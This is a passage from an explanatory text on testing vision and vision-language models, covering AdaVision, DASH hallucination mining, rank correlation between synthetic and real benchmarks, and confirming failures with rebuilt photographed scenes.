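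### Searching among existing images

A tester who searches existing images from the start doesn't have to check whether failures found on generated images recur on photographs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, an interactive tool for finding failures this way. A person enters a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to retrieve matching images from LAION-5B. The tested model processes these images, and the person marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic. An image is off-topic if it doesn't fit the description or would be unrealistic in the model's intended use.

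AdaVision uses these judgments in its next search. It mixes the vectors of up to three images, preferably failures, into one vector, then rotates this vector toward the description's vector by a random fraction of the angle between them before searching. With a small rotation, the search returns images that resemble the earlier failures, and with a large one it returns images closer to the description. Small classifiers trained on the person's marks move likely failures to the top of the results. The language model GPT-3 suggests new descriptions.

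Forty people with training in machine learning each spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes using AdaVision and another using an ordinary CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses with AdaVision, while only one did with the ordinary search. A strong ImageNet classifier, for example, tended to answer "microwave" for kitchen countertops without a microwave, and Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

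Gao and colleagues report failure rates orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues, but the two rates measure different things. AdaVision deliberately retrieves images that resemble earlier failures, so the share of failures is higher among its results than among all images that fit the description. Wiles and colleagues measured the rate across everything Imagen produced from a prompt. AdaVision's results are good evidence that a failure exists on real images, but estimating how common it is requires a fresh sample chosen independently of earlier failures.

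AdaVision needs no check for generator errors, and the person using it removes most mismatched images during the search. However, it can find a failure only if the collection contains examples of it and CLIP matches them to the text query or to an earlier failure.

### Generated images as search queries

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses generated images to find real ones in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes associated with it, without mentioning the object. One version, DASH-LLM, searches with these descriptions directly. The other, DASH-OPT, generates an image from each description and then changes the image until it misleads the tested model.

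DASH-OPT adjusts the inputs $C$ of a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, which produces the image $g(C)$, to minimize

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes} \mid g(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(g(C))\big).$$

The first term is low when the tested model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object. The second is low when a separate object detector doesn't find it, which discourages the generator from drawing the object. This search has all the dangers of optimization described earlier, including adversarial texture. But the generated picture serves only as a query, so an artifact in it can waste a search without being recorded as a failure.

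The method then proceeds as follows:

1. For each of the 50 queries, it retrieves 20 similar images from ReLAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B.
2. It keeps those for which the tested model answers "yes" and the detector's confidence that the object is present stays below 0.1.
3. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones, removes near duplicates and applies the same two conditions.
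4. It groups the remaining images into clusters.

The third step separates systematic failures from isolated ones, because a cluster forms only if several similar images mislead the model.

In one case, the object was a leopard, and the optimization started from a description of cracks in a rock and turned the rock into beads. The vision-language model PaliGemma also reported leopards in real pictures of beads, perhaps because beads with a leopard pattern exist. A person writing test prompts would probably not have thought to try beads.

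Across 380 objects and three tested models, the two versions found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. The generated queries found more than the text queries for every model.

| Tested model | Images found with text queries | Images found with generated queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 |

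These are counts of failures, so they don't show what share of the generated failures recurred on real images. A query that turned up no real failures might have depended on an artifact, or the collection might have held too few similar pictures.

To check the detector, people looked at ten images for each of the 380 objects that DASH-OPT had found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of the images and 7.8% were ambiguous, so about 87% were clear failures. Augustin and colleagues did the same check for POPE, a test built on COCO photographs. Of the 137 images in which PaliGemma had supposedly reported an object that wasn't there, 25.5% contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous. Real photographs can thus have less reliable labels than automatically selected images, for the same reason that generator errors accumulate among mined failures.

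How often the failures carried over to other models varied widely. On average, the images misled a model built on CLIP's image encoder 60% of the time, a similar model with a different encoder 43%, Qwen2-VL 18% to 19% and Llama 3.2-VL 11%. Some of the difference arises because some models answer "yes" more readily in general. The wording of the question also matters. Over 11 versions of the question, PaliGemma still answered "yes" to 71.6% of its own failures on average, but only to 31% when the question resembled one from its training.

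Augustin and colleagues also had two people check a smaller set of 1,341 images that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to select the images, reported seeing the missing object in 23% of them. Newer models may do better, but this is clear evidence that the failures were not limited to the models used in the search.

DASH took real images from the web, but many are not photographs. The clusters include cartoon frogs, harbors built in Minecraft and scenes from other video games. Such images are a fair test for a model that has to handle anything users upload, but someone testing a model for a car's camera would first have to remove them.

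### Do generated tests rank models correctly?

Many testers want to choose between models more than they want to know about one particular mistake. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a minimum standard for this purpose. A generated test need not reproduce the models' scores on real images, but it should put the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

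$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It equals 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how close the pairs of scores are to a straight line. Both can equal 1 even if every score on the generated images is 20 points too low.

In one of the larger comparisons, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a category. All were trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The researchers trained an add-on to Stable Diffusion to draw street scenes from Cityscapes label maps, then used it to generate the same scenes at night, in rain, snow or fog, or in India. They compared the models' scores on these images with their scores on real photographs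 taken under such conditions. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores for two versions of the generator.

| Generator | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

High correlations are easy to get when the models differ greatly in quality, because a better model tends to do better on any test. Loiseau and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the scores from ordinary Cityscapes photographs. For small changes, such as fog, these photographs predicted the scores about as well as the generated images did. At night, the correlation was more than twice as high for the generated images, so they added information where the conditions differed most from the training photographs. About 500 images were enough for a stable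 estimate.

Results are similar for simpler computer-made changes to photographs. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), the models' average accuracy on photographs with added noise, blur and similar effects correlated at 0.78 to 0.86 with their accuracy in real bad weather. But when *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) examined effects individually, it found a strong correlation for artificial snow and only weak ones for artificial fog and brightness changes.

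*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports two drone tests with opposite outcomes. For the first, the researchers used Nano Banana Pro to add debris to real drone images of roads. People reviewed the edited images and drew a box around every piece of debris. The test scored four models on detecting debris in 200 generated images and 76 real ones, using F1, which falls with both missed objects and false alarms.

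| Model | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

The four models rank in the same order on both sets, so $\rho = 1$. Gemini came first in all 10,000 resamples of the images on both sets, but the order of the other three was uncertain. The models did not fail in the same way on the two sets, however. Rex-Omni produced 1.91 false alarms per real image and 10.24 per generated image, while the number of objects it found hardly changed. A tester who counted its false alarms on generated images would have greatly overestimated how often they occur on real photographs.

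The second test compared four detectors of people and vehicles on 446 generated images and 1,610 real ones from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. The best detector on the real images came last on the generated ones, and the other three each moved up one place, giving a rank correlation of $\rho = -0.2$. The real scores ranged only from 18.25 to 20.45 out of 100, and Zhi and colleagues did not resample the images here, so the order on the real images may be uncertain. The generated images showed scenes such as fires and illegal fishing instead of VisDrone's usual traffic, so the difference in scenes may explain much of the disagreement.

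The researchers compared the generated images with real ones of the same kinds of scene and found that the generated images had too few small objects. In three of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or less of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. A detector's skill at finding small objects therefore has little effect on its score in such a test. A person checking the images one at a time would not notice this fault, because each image could be correct.

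For ordinary classification, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from their descriptions. Classifiers' error on the generated images indicated at least the direction of their error on photographs, even though a neural network could easily tell the generated images from the photographs. Generated images can therefore be useful for testing even when they are detectably different from photographs.

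These correlations don't show that a particular mined failure recurs on real photographs, because two models can rank in the same order on both sets while making different mistakes on each.

### Rebuilding the scene

The most direct test is to rebuild the scene that caused the failure and photograph it. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, for a system that describes the inside of a car, including whether the driver wears a seat belt. They made their test images with 3D graphics software, which places every object exactly where the tester specifies and so avoids the errors of text-to-image models. They rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car with volunteers, luggage and a baby doll, which took up to six hours. Three people confirmed that all the rebuilt scenes matched the originals.

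In 89% of cases, the system was either right about a feature in both the rendered image and the photograph or wrong about it in both. The 12 features included the seat belt and a suitcase. The 89% includes features the system got right in both images, so it could be this high even if no failure recurred. For example, if the system had been wrong about 5.5% of the features in the rendered images and a different 5.5% in the photographs, agreement would still have been 89%. The better measure is the share of failures on rendered images that the system repeated on the photograph. The scenes also came from both passed and failed tests. To estimate recurrence precisely, a tester would rebuild mainly scenes from failed tests, with some from passed tests as a control.

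Sorokin and colleagues also tried making the rendered images look more like photographs. Copying the colors and blur of a real image raised agreement by 2.6%. Image-editing models such as Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1 were less useful because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera angle.

### When there are no photographs

The reason to require photographs is that a search can select faults of the generator as easily as faults of the tested model, and human checks catch only the visible generator faults. A failure that recurs on photographs can't depend on the generator. The envelopes and the lighters show the risk of relying on generated images alone, because their very high failure rates on those images fell to zero or close to it on the search results.

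The case against requiring this for every finding is that photographs are missing where the tests are most needed. Metzen and colleagues point out that a kind of image that is rare today can become common when a model is used in a new setting. A car maker may want to test a camera system before the car's interior exists. If every finding needed a few hundred matching photographs, testers would mostly confirm failures on common scenes and dismiss the rest for lack of data, even though a lack of photographs is no evidence that a model works.

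A shortage of real images also affects the generator. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes unrealistic generated images of rare driving conditions and suggests that the generators were trained on too few real examples.

The two standards support different claims. A tester with enough correctly labeled photographs and a control group can claim that the model makes the mistake more often on photographs of this kind, and can estimate the rate for the source they came from. A tester with generated images that people have checked can claim that the model made these mistakes and that the description makes them more common with this generator. That is enough to justify collecting more data or adding a safeguard, especially if a mistake would be dangerous, but not to state how often the model will fail in use or, as the minivan case showed, to conclude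 that another model is safe.

Often, testers lack real photographs only because nobody has taken them. Vendrow and colleagues photographed plates themselves to confirm that empty ones confused their classifier, and a tester could likewise photograph an orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A few dozen staged photographs can confirm a mistake that happens a third of the time, but a tester would still need hundreds to confirm one that happens once in 140 images, such as mistaking a fly for a bee.
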